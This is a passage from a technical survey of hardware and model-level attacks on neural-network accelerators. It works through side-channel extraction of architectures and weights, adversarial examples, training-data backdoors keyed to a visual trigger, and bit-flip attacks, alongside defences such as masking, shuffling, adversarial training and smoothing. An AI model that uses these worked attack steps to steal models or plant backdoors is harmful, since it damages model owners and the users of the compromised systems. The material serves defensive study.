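Potluri and Aysu needed about 43,000 queries to recover a digit classifier with 100,480 weights, compared with about three million for the 2020 query attack on a network of the same size. However, they tested the attack on a simulated accelerator, with fully connected layers and high-precision weights. The attacker also has to know the architecture, have access to the debug port and work out which position in the scan chain corresponds to which register. A company that tests chips for other manufacturers would be well placed to do this.

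Designers of cryptographic chips already secure scan chains with methods such as resetting the registers whenever the chip enters test mode. Potluri and Aysu expect that accelerator designers could adapt these methods, with some overhead. Disabling the scan port before sale is simpler but prevents testing in the field.

### Layer sizes from memory traffic

Even if the camera's maker has disabled the port and encrypted the DRAM, a probe on the memory bus still picks up the address and timing of each access, and whether it is a read or a write. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain how an attacker infers the network's architecture from this information.

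The accelerator writes each layer's results to memory and reads them back, but it reads the weights without writing them, so the attacker can tell the two apart. Each block of data occupies a contiguous range of addresses, so the attacker can work out the block's size from the length of the range.

Suppose that at one byte per value, a layer reads 16,384 bytes of earlier results and 4,608 bytes of weights, then writes 32,768 bytes. From the previous layer, the attacker knows that the input is a 32 × 32 grid with 16 channels, or values per grid point. A convolutional layer slides small square kernels across this grid. If the kernels are k × k and the output has c channels, then ignoring biases

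number of weights = k² × 16 × c = 4,608

If the output grid is also 32 × 32, c must be 32,768 / 1,024 = 32, which gives k² = 9 and a 3 × 3 kernel. A 16 × 16 output would have 128 channels and give k² = 2.25, which is impossible because k has to be a whole number. No other square output grid works either, unless the layer enlarges its input.

Several architectures may still fit the observed sizes. The attacker can rule out more of them by timing each layer, since a layer's running time is roughly proportional to its number of multiplications. They can then train the remaining candidates briefly and discard those that learn badly. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this approach left only 24 candidates for AlexNet, an image classifier.

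Traffic can also reveal something about the weights if the accelerator saves bandwidth by not writing zeros. An attacker who can choose inputs then sees when a neuron's output stops being zero. With x₂ at zero, the neuron above switches on as x₁ passes 2. At that point 2w₁ + b = 0, so w₁ is −1/2 times the bias. The query attack extracts the same information from kinks, but here the attacker does not need to see the model's answers. Encryption does not prevent this attack because the attacker only counts the values written.

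A co-tenant can observe something similar without a probe. Programs on the same processor share its cache, a small fast memory, and one program can tell from its own delays which parts another has used. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Cache Telepathy, an attack that detects calls to standard matrix-multiplication routines and works out the matrix sizes. It reduced the possible architectures for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. It doesn't reveal the weights, because the sequence of calls is usually the same whatever the weights are. Cloud providers can give each customer a separate part of the cache, but each customer's programs then have less cache and may run more slowly.

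### Architecture from power use and emissions

Circuits draw current when bits switch between 0 and 1, and changing currents produce electromagnetic waves. The owner of the device can measure the current on the chip's power supply or hold a small antenna over the chip. A recording of either signal during one inference is called a trace.

Some features are visible in a single trace: convolutional layers produce long repetitive patterns, and activation functions produce shorter ones. In *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) tested how fine the distinctions can be by running two convolutions on a Xilinx board, with 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 kernels. Both need 7,800 multiplications for a 28 × 28 image, yet their emissions differed enough to tell them apart. The paper also warns that most published attacks cover only square kernels and other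 common choices, and would give wrong results for an unusual network.

TPUXtract, an attack from North Carolina State University on Google's Edge TPU, works out the structure of unfamiliar networks one layer at a time by comparing the chip's emissions with templates it builds as it goes. It recovers settings such as layer type, number of filters, kernel size and stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) with a reported accuracy of 99.91%, but it does not recover weights.

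An attacker who rents part of the same FPGA as the victim does not need to be near the chip. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensor built from the FPGA's ordinary logic. It sends a signal down a line of small delays and counts how far the signal gets in a fixed time. When the neighbouring circuit draws more power, the shared supply voltage drops and the signal slows. The victim was NVDLA, an open accelerator design from Nvidia. The team recorded sensor traces from 160 randomly generated networks and trained a model to convert a trace into a list of the network's layers. The attack needed one trace of the victim and made errors of less than 1%. However, the training and test traces came from the same 160 networks, which is an easier test than recognising a network the attacker has never run.

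### Correlation power analysis by hand

Recovering weights requires statistical analysis of many traces, and the standard method is correlation power analysis. The attacker, who knows the inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how power consumption would vary across inputs if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measurements.

A common way to predict power is to count the one-bits in the result of each multiplication, on the assumption that a value with more ones takes more energy to store. Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker is comparing the candidates 5 and 3:

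| Input | Product with 5 | One-bits | Product with 3 | One-bits | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 = 101 | 2 | 3 = 11 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10 = 1010 | 2 | 6 = 110 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 35 = 100011 | 3 | 21 = 10101 | 3 | 3.0 |

The attacker then calculates the correlation r between each list of predictions h and the readings p:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

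Here h̄ and p̄ are averages. For the candidate 5, h̄ is 2.75 and p̄ is 2.8, and the result is

r = 3.0 / √(2.75 × 3.30) ≈ 1.00

For the candidate 3,

r = 0.20 / √(0.75 × 3.30) ≈ 0.13

The attacker chooses 5 based on the third input, because 15 has four one-bits and 9 has only two. The readings can be in any unit, since scale and constant background do not affect correlation.

This method cannot distinguish 5 from 10, 20, 40 and so on. Doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end, so the products for 10, which are 10, 20, 30 and 70, have 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits, the same as the products for 5. All these candidates therefore get the same correlation, however many traces the attacker collects.

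The attacker can avoid this problem by targeting the next step, in which the chip adds the product to a running total. Suppose the total starts at 1. Adding the products for 5 changes it to 6, 11, 16 and 36, which flips 3, 2, 2 and 3 bits. Adding the products for 10 changes it to 11, 21, 31 and 71, which flips 2, 2, 4 and 3 bits, so the predictions now differ. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that, for this reason, counting flipped bits in the running total has given better results.

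Testing the weights one at a time also keeps the work manageable. A 3 × 3 kernel with 8-bit weights has 256⁹ possible settings, but the attacker tests 256 candidates for the first weight, fixes that weight's value, and repeats the process for the other eight, for a total of 2,304 tests.

### Experiments on real chips

CSI NN, published by Batina and colleagues in 2019, attacked small processors that carry out one operation at a time. It used electromagnetic traces to find the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the activation functions of a fully connected network. It then used correlation to recover the 32-bit weights, to a precision of 7 bits according to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues. Potluri and Aysu report that a few thousand queries were enough to recover the significant digits of a weight, but that CSI NN did not give the total number of queries or the largest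 error for a complete network.

Accelerators are harder to read a model out of because they do many calculations in parallel. In a 256 × 256 array of multipliers like that of Google's larger TPUs, 65,536 units may be working at once. Potluri and Koushanfar describe how an attacker who can choose the inputs can partly get around this by setting most of them to zero, so that only one unit does any real work.

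The earlier weight attacks on FPGAs that Yan and colleagues list needed between 10,000 and 60,000 runs and targeted simplified accelerators that researchers had built themselves. Commercial chips have been harder to attack. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt on an edge accelerator with an undisclosed design that did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. Gongye and colleagues later recovered 8-bit weights from a commercial Xilinx accelerator, although its manufacturer encrypts the circuit design.

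BarraCUDA showed that small GPUs leak as well. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it recorded about 15 million traces over ten days with a probe near the GPU core of an Nvidia Jetson Nano. It used a statistical test to find when weights and biases affected the signal, then applied correlation at those moments to recover their values in convolutional layers. The attacker had to know the architecture and choose the inputs. The 2026 Kraken attack extended this kind of analysis to a GPU's matrix units, on a network with only two layers.

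Emissions can also expose the user's data. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues trained a classifier on the emissions of a chip that was recognising handwritten digits. The classifier identified the digit correctly 88.6% of the time without using any information about the network.

### The distance to a large model

Most weight attacks have recovered a single 3 × 3 kernel, or nine weights, according to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues. The security camera's network has 25 million weights. Their analysis suggests that the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so size alone does not make an attack impossible. Testing 256 candidates for each of the camera's weights would take 6.4 billion correlations, which is feasible if the traces are good enough.

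Collecting and storing the traces may be harder. EfficientNet, an image classifier of moderate size, takes about 19.5 milliseconds to run on an Edge TPU. At 1.25 billion samples a second, an oscilloscope would record about 24 million samples in that time. At one byte per sample, 15 million such traces would fill about 370 terabytes. Attackers can save space by keeping only the part of each trace they need, but they then have to repeat the measurements or the analysis for every layer.

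Errors in the weights recovered from the first layer also make the second layer harder to attack, because the attacker has to use those weights to calculate the second layer's inputs and predict its power use. In an example based on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, each value in the second layer depends on 27 first-layer kernels, so errors with variance σ² grow to a variance of about 27σ².

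Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated the effect by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet needed a correlation of at least 0.9994 between the original and noisy weights to stay above 77.8% accuracy. They estimated that existing attacks achieve at most 0.9975, so these attacks seem too imprecise to copy MobileNet with that accuracy. DenseNet-121, which has more than four times as many layers, needed only 0.997 to stay above 80%, so depth is a poor guide to which networks are safe. A thief could also repair a damaged copy by training it further on their own data.

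No published attack has come close to reading all the weights of a large model from power or emissions. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues state in *No TPU Left Behind* (2026) that nobody has yet demonstrated side-channel attacks on language models running on edge devices. For the camera's maker, unencrypted flash or DRAM is a far more urgent problem than an attacker with an antenna. If the flash and DRAM are secure and the network is small or only partly secret, side channels become a realistic threat.

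### Masking

Circuit designers have several ways to break the link between secret values and measurements. These defences hide information but do not prevent wrong answers. If an attacker changes a weight from 5 to 69 by flipping one bit, a chip with perfect masking will hide the new value but still use it in its computations.

Masking splits a secret value into random shares and computes on each share separately. In arithmetic masking, the shares add up to the secret modulo some number, which means that the sum starts again from zero when it reaches that number. Modulo 16, the chip can represent 5 as the shares 9 and 12:

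9 + 12 = 21, and 21 − 16 = 5

It chooses the first share at random each time, so the next inference might use 2 and 3 instead. Someone who sees only one share learns nothing, since every value from 0 to 15 is equally likely whatever the secret is.

To multiply by an input of 3, the accelerator multiplies each share by 3 separately. The first share becomes 27, which is 11 modulo 16, and the second becomes 36, which is 4 modulo 16. They add up to 15, which is 5 × 3. Additions also work share by share. A real accelerator needs a modulus much larger than 16 so that its sums do not wrap around by accident.

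ReLU is difficult to compute on shares because its output depends on whether the secret is negative, and the signs of the shares don't determine that. In the usual 4-bit notation, the numbers from 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so the shares 9 and 12 are both negative, although their secret, 5, is positive. Applying ReLU to each share would give 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 5. The shares 2 and 3 represent the same secret, but both are positive. The secret's sign depends on how the lower digits carry over when the chip adds the shares, and adding them without protection would reveal the secret.

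In Boolean masking, shares combine bit by bit through exclusive OR (XOR), which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One way to split 5, or 0101, is

1010 XOR 1111 = 0101

The first bit shows the sign. Its shares are 1 and 1, which combine to 0, meaning positive. No other bit affects the sign, so the circuit can carry out ReLU on the shares of the sign bit without putting the number back together. But the chip can't reinterpret one kind of share as the other, because 1010 and 1111 are 10 and 15, which add up to 9 modulo 16 rather than 5. It needs a protected conversion circuit before and after each ReLU layer, and Lee and colleagues warn that the overhead may become prohibitive in large networks with many layers.

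Using Boolean masking throughout avoids the conversions but adds a lot of overhead to arithmetic, because designers have to modify every logic gate. In one accelerator, splitting values into three Boolean shares increased energy use 37.9-fold. Its designers reduced this by allowing only powers of two as weights. Multiplying by 4, for instance, shifts the binary digits two places to the left, which is easy to do on each share. The finished chip still used 5.5 times as much energy as an unprotected version and took up 64% more area. Restricting the weights barely affected accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats, but may reduce it more in harder ones.

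Masking can also leak through details of the circuit. The first masked accelerator, designed for networks with one-bit weights, used ordinary additions where arithmetic masking calls for modular ones, which exposed the sign bit. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers covered the leak with logic that uses nearly constant power, then replaced it with a fully masked design. Even sound masking with two shares only protects against attackers who analyse one share at a time. Combining measurements of both can still reveal the secret, although noise makes this much harder. Masking also needs a steady supply of random bits, and it leaves the length and order of the layers visible.

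### Shuffling and noise

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications for each inference. If a chip shuffles the nine multiplications for a 3 × 3 kernel, it is working on the attacker's chosen weight at any given moment in only about one inference in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, and since the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 81 times as many as without shuffling. An attacker who adds up the readings from all nine moments needs only about nine times as many. Shuffling over more multiplications offers more protection.

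On a parallel accelerator, the designer can also randomise which unit does each multiplication, to confuse an attacker whose antenna can isolate signals from one part of the chip. Lee and colleagues describe a design that does both and adds a circuit to even out total power use. They report that several defences, including this one, need around twice the area and power of an unprotected chip, or more, to run at the same speed.

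Added noise works in a similar way. A designer can include circuits that switch at random, or vary the power use in some other way unrelated to the weights. Where this noise dominates, doubling its amplitude quadruples the number of traces the attacker needs. The extra switching uses energy whether or not anyone is measuring. Metal shielding weakens emissions without adding much delay, but it takes up space, and an owner with time and tools can remove it.

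Most of these changes have to go into the chip before manufacture, but Kurian and colleagues developed a form of shuffling for Edge TPUs that are already in use. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but almost the same accuracy, and select one version of each layer at random for each inference. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible networks. The Edge TPU can't choose between versions directly, so for convolutional layers it runs all of them, multiplies the chosen version's output by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the results.

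To measure leakage, the team compared traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. The t score measures how clearly the two sets differ, and engineers usually take a value above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. With two versions of each layer in a small digit classifier, t fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. The first layer handles the input directly, and changing the weights does not hide the input. Protecting two layers of EfficientNet with three versions each reduced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and made inference take 3.17 times as long.

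In a stronger configuration with eight versions, most of the second layer fell below 4.5, though the first layer still reached 42. That test used only 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000 traces and over 120 with the 15 million that BarraCUDA used. By the same rule, an attacker could reverse the fall from 312 to 101 with about ten times as many traces. The defence increases the number of traces an attacker needs by a factor that the maker can estimate, but it does not eliminate the leak.

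### Hiding memory traffic

Masking and shuffling inside the chip do not change which addresses appear on the memory bus. The most thorough remedy is oblivious RAM, which rearranges and repeats memory accesses so that the visible pattern is unrelated to the real one. This protection is mathematically guaranteed, but it adds so much delay and traffic that accelerator designers have looked for defenses with less overhead.

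The accelerator can add false accesses. In the earlier example, the attacker worked out a 3 × 3 kernel from 4,608 bytes of weights. If the accelerator also read 3,584 unneeded bytes, the total would be 8,192 and the same calculation would give a 4 × 4 kernel. This would add about 7% to the layer's traffic. The accelerator can also keep some results on the chip so that the attacker counts too few layers, or divide one layer into several so that they count too many. Lee and colleagues describe a design that mixes the accesses of neighbouring layers to hide the boundary between them.

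Liu and colleagues report that shuffling data in memory, adding false accesses and randomising addresses can together increase the number of plausible architectures exponentially. In published tests, attackers who relied on the altered traffic reconstructed networks that performed worse than the original. But these methods lack the guarantee of oblivious RAM, and an attacker who knows how the defence works may be able to discount some of the false traffic. The owner of a device can also combine bus traffic with measurements of power or emissions, which may still reveal how much computation each layer does because false accesses do not make the multipliers work for longer.

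## Misleading a model through its inputs or training data

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers without touching the hardware. They can alter the input x so that an intact model gets it wrong, or tamper with the training examples so that the weights W are already corrupted when the developer installs them.

### Searching for a harmful change

Training reduces a number called the loss, L, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. To make an adversarial example, an attacker does the opposite. They leave the weights alone and look for a small change d to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

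maximise L(f(x + d; W), t), with every entry of d between −ε and ε

Here t is the true label and ε is the most that any one input value may change. The quickest method uses the gradient ∇ₓL, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the one-step formula

d = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

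The alarm from the query attack computes z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. When both readings are 0.3, z is 0.5 and the alarm gives a probability p of 0.62 that someone is in the room. The loss for the true label "person" is −ln p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) × (2, 3), or about (−0.76, −1.13). Both entries are negative, so an attacker with ε = 0.12 raises the loss by lowering both readings by 0.12. Then z falls to −0.1 and p to 0.475, and the alarm reports an empty room.

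A model with more inputs needs a much smaller change to each. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If a model like the alarm had a weight of average size 0.01 for each of them, changing every value by 1/255 of its range, which is too little to notice, would move z by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

That is enough to reduce a probability from 95% to 5%. The 2014 paper argues that real networks, though not linear like the alarm, are linear enough for small changes to add up in the same way. One of its networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

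The one-step method is fast but crude, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that several smaller steps work better. The attacker takes a step, pulls any value that exceeds the limit back within it, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Calculating the gradient requires the weights, though an attacker can estimate it from queries or use a stolen copy of the model. The burglar who walks past the security camera controls only part of the picture, but can change that part as much as they like. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) mentions stickers on a stop sign that lead a network to read it as a yield sign.

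### Backdoors learned from training data

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training examples. A crude version changes some labels to make the model less accurate. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. For the camera, the attacker could take pictures of people, add a small yellow square to each and label them "empty". Training reduces the loss on these pictures as well as the others, and the easiest way for the model to fit them is to learn that a yellow square means "empty".

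The alarm can illustrate why the owner is unlikely to notice. Give it a third input, x₃, which is 1 when the square is in view and 0 otherwise. After training on the poisoned examples, it might compute

z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 10x₃ − 1

If a person produces readings of 1 and 1, z is 4 and the alarm reports a 98% chance that someone is there. If the person carries the yellow square, z is −6 and the chance falls to 0.2%. The owner's test data contains no yellow squares, so x₃ is always zero and the third weight has no effect on the measured accuracy.

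The camera's maker is exposed to this attack if it gathers pictures from the web, pays contractors to label them or starts from a model that somebody else trained.

### Why the hardware reports nothing wrong

When the camera films the burglar's jacket, its accelerator loads the right weights and computes f correctly. Error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra memory bits to repair or detect a few flipped bits, finds no errors, and the authentication tags match. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the chip and the firmware and software running on it, is also accurate.

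The same is true of a trained backdoor. Unlike a backdoor that an attacker creates later by flipping bits or altering circuits, it is already in the weights when the developer encrypts and tags them, so the hardware protects it along with the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a little noise in the input can change a prediction, but misleading inputs fall outside the three classes of hardware weakness they survey, which are off-chip components, on-chip structures and hardware trojans.

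A chip can authenticate the data from the image sensor, which would stop someone from altering pictures on the wire between them. Authentication would not help against the jacket, because the sensor records the jacket accurately. Similarly, a digital signature on training data can show who supplied it but not whether the labels are correct.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Developers write it as a min-max problem:

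minimise over W the average of [maximise over d: L(f(x + d; W), t)]

The inner part is the attacker's search described earlier. For each batch of training images, the developer attacks the current model to find a harmful d for every image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, the developer attacks the updated model.

Repeating the attack throughout training takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. The trained model has the same number of weights as one trained without the attack and runs at the same speed on any accelerator.

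An adversarially trained model also makes more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with the best standard models. RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in 1,000 classes.

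| Benchmark | Largest change per value (ε) | Best standard model | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, the robust model would mislabel 212 and the best standard model 90. Part of this difference comes from the models' different architectures. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

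The most robust models in the table come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which takes adversarially trained models and adds a step that suppresses small variations in their internal values. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench has no entry newer than 2024.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. People also scored about 90% in their small test, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits, which means part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark.

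Adversarial training also does not guarantee robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when such a model survives a test, this shows only that a particular attack failed. The robust accuracies in the table are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the owner makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the most likely label has probability pA and the runner-up pB, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

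R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, where each value ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose s is 0.5 and the camera's classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "person" and 10% "empty". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

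Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. A shift of a given size carries the most copies over the decision boundary if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. With 90% of the copies on one side of such a boundary, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations away from it, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. A shift of 0.3 would leave at least 75% of the votes for "person", and a shift of 0.64 could produce a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

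An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change a single colour value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each. These changes are small compared with the ImageNet attacks in the table, which can change all 150,528 values by 4/255, a distance of 6.1. If the burglar's jacket covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of their colour values by half its range, the distance is 43. The guarantee covers neither the ImageNet attacks nor the jacket. The table's robust accuracies don't apply to the jacket either, because its changes exceed the limit on each value.

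The owner cannot calculate pA and pB exactly and has to estimate them by running the model many times. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee. A camera that processes ten images a second would need almost 17 minutes for 10,000 copies. Even a vote among 100 copies, which would not give a useful estimate of R, would take ten seconds. The number of copies also limits the guarantee. If all 10,000 receive the same label, the owner can only conclude that pA is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 1.6 when s is 0.5.

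Noise also makes images harder to classify. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct labels for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes of up to 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues raised these figures to 74% and 79%. They first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, and train the classifier on the cases where this works worst. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 74% could be off by about nine points. Their diffusion model has 552 million weights, 22 times as many as the camera's classifier, and has to process every noisy copy. Against changes of up to 3.0, the guaranteed share falls to 29%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes smoothing as limited to small attacks and harmful to accuracy.

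### Finding a backdoor

Neither defence reliably removes a trained backdoor, so developers have to look for one. For each label, they can search for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. Making the model label an arbitrary picture "car" normally takes a large patch, so if a tiny square is enough for "empty", that label is suspect. Developers who have the training data can also compare the network's internal values for all the pictures labelled "empty". The poisoned pictures often form a separate group, because the network classifies them by the square.

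Both methods depend on assumptions about the trigger. An attacker can break these assumptions by using a faint pattern spread over the whole picture or, if they control the training, by making the model's internal values for poisoned pictures resemble those for ordinary ones. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but a developer who never finds the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.

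*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the guarantee of smoothing to training data by randomising the labels instead of the pictures. This guarantee covers flipped labels but not the yellow square attack, which also changes the pictures.

### Accelerators that run a detector

Several groups have designed accelerators that look for adversarial inputs while the model runs. In *DNNGuard*, Wang, Hou and colleagues put a neural network accelerator and a general-purpose processor core on one chip, so that a detector can run beside the model and share data with it. They tested six networks with three existing detectors and report an average speed-up of 1.42 times over other advanced accelerators. The design improves only speed, so an attacker who can fool one of these detectors in software can also fool it on this chip.

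Ptolemy, the design by Gan and colleagues, checks an input by tracing its route through the network. It works backwards from the predicted label and marks the neurons that contributed most at each layer. These neurons form the input's activation path. For each label, the developer has already combined the activation paths of about 100 correctly classified training images into a class path. If a picture of a burglar is classified as "empty" but few of its marked neurons are on the class path for "empty", the chip flags it.

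The most accurate version scored 0.94 on AlexNet. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This may not be good enough for the camera. It processes 864,000 images a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 8,640 false alarms.

Ptolemy adds only 5.2% to the chip's area, but its effect on speed depends on the version and the network. The most accurate version takes 12.3 times as long as ordinary inference on AlexNet and 195 times as long on the deeper ResNet18. The fastest adds 2.1% to inference time on AlexNet and takes 2.1 times as long on ResNet18. It is faster largely because it uses a simpler rule, marking neurons whose values exceed a fixed threshold, which the chip can apply to one layer while it computes the next.

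Gan and colleagues also tested Ptolemy against attackers who know how it works. These attackers altered an image until its internal values resembled those of an ordinary image with the target label. The more layers they matched, the less accurate the detector became, though it still caught many of the attacks. The test probably understates the danger, because it required attackers to match the internal values, which is harder than matching only the path, and matching the path is enough to escape detection. Gan and colleagues chose this version because the gradient method cannot work directly with the path, and they left better searches to future work. Other researchers have broken several defences that had passed their designers' own tests against informed attackers.

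### Accelerators that add randomness

Attackers calculate d for a particular model, so some designers change the model slightly from one inference to the next. One method uses arithmetic units that support several numerical precisions and switches between them at random. A weight of 0.8 becomes 0.75 if the chip rounds to quarters and 1 if it rounds to halves, and a change to the input that fools one version of the model may not fool another. An attacker who knows the available precisions can average the gradient over all of them and look for an input change that fools most versions. Against the alarm, this averaging would be unnecessary, because the signs in the one-step formula stay the same as long as the rounded weights are positive.

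The survey *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022) describes a chip with deliberately imprecise arithmetic that made LeNet-5 87.5% more robust while halving its power use, but the test involved handwritten digits and attackers with no knowledge of the model. In *DNNShield* (2022), Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues found that earlier defences based on imprecise arithmetic were inadequate against adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

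Their own design detects attacks by running the full network, running it again with randomly chosen weights left out, and comparing the outputs, because an adversarial label tends to be less stable than a correct one. The design disturbs the model more when the model is more confident. It detected 86% of attacks on VGG16, an older image classifier, and 88% on ResNet50. *HASI* (2021) describes a similar detector that injects noise into the model, and reports that it withstands attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

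The hardware mainly reduces the slowdown that detection causes. Detection by random omission slows inference by a factor of 15 to 25 on an ordinary GPU, compared with 1.53 to 2 on the *DNNShield* accelerator. If the camera takes 50 milliseconds to classify an image, a factor of 2 still allows ten images a second, while a factor of 15 allows fewer than two. The algorithm would flag the same images on a slower chip. A dedicated chip can also isolate the detector so that an intruder in the camera's operating system cannot switch it off, but this does not help if the burglar wears a jacket that the detector misses.

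## Corrupting a model's weights or computations

An attacker can change the weights W after the developer has installed them, or make the chip miscalculate f(x; W). Unlike an adversarial jacket or a poisoned training set, these attacks leave evidence that the hardware could detect, because a stored number or a result differs from the correct one.

### How much one bit can change

The security camera stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number. The top bit is worth −128 and the others 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4. Flipping the top bit turns it into

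−128 + 4 + 1 = −123

Models on GPUs often use 16-bit floating-point numbers instead. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e and ten give a fraction m:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For 0.5, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and m is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 30 (11110) and the value to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives 0.5005.

A network can tolerate noise and still be vulnerable to a single flip because small random errors largely cancel, while one flipped bit can cause a large error that nothing offsets. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights that are +5 or −5 at random. The products largely cancel, so their sum is typically about √1000 × 5, or 158. If every weight is off by 1 in a random direction, the sum typically moves by only about 32, whereas one flipped top bit moves it by 128. With floating-point weights of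 +0.5 or −0.5, the typical sum is about 16, and one flipped exponent bit can add almost 32,768, about 2,000 times as much. The neuron's output can then far outweigh the other values that later layers use.

An 8-bit integer weight always stays between −128 and 127, so one bit flip usually disrupts only one neuron among thousands, and an attacker needs several well-chosen flips. In a floating-point model, almost any weight is a suitable target because most trained weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, and flipping the top exponent bit of a normal 16-bit number that small multiplies it by 65,536.

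### Ranking the bits

An attacker who knows the weights can look for the most harmful bits with the gradient, as in the search for adversarial examples. This time the gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the inputs stay fixed:

predicted rise in loss = gradient × change in the weight

Flipping a bit can only change a weight by a fixed amount in one direction, so the steepest gradient does not always belong to the best target:

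| Weight | In binary | Gradient | Most harmful flip | Change in weight | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | −0.004 | top bit | −128 | 0.51 |
| −20 | 11101100 | 0.010 | top bit | +128 | 1.28 |
| 90 | 01011010 | 0.020 | third bit | +32 | 0.64 |

The loss is most sensitive to the weight of 90, but flipping its top bit would lower the weight and so reduce the loss. The best flip for that weight adds only 32. The attacker can increase the loss more by flipping the top bit of the weight of −20, which changes it to 108.

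The prediction is rough because a bit flip is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. The search therefore tests the most promising flips on a copy of the model, keeps the one that raises the actual loss most, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

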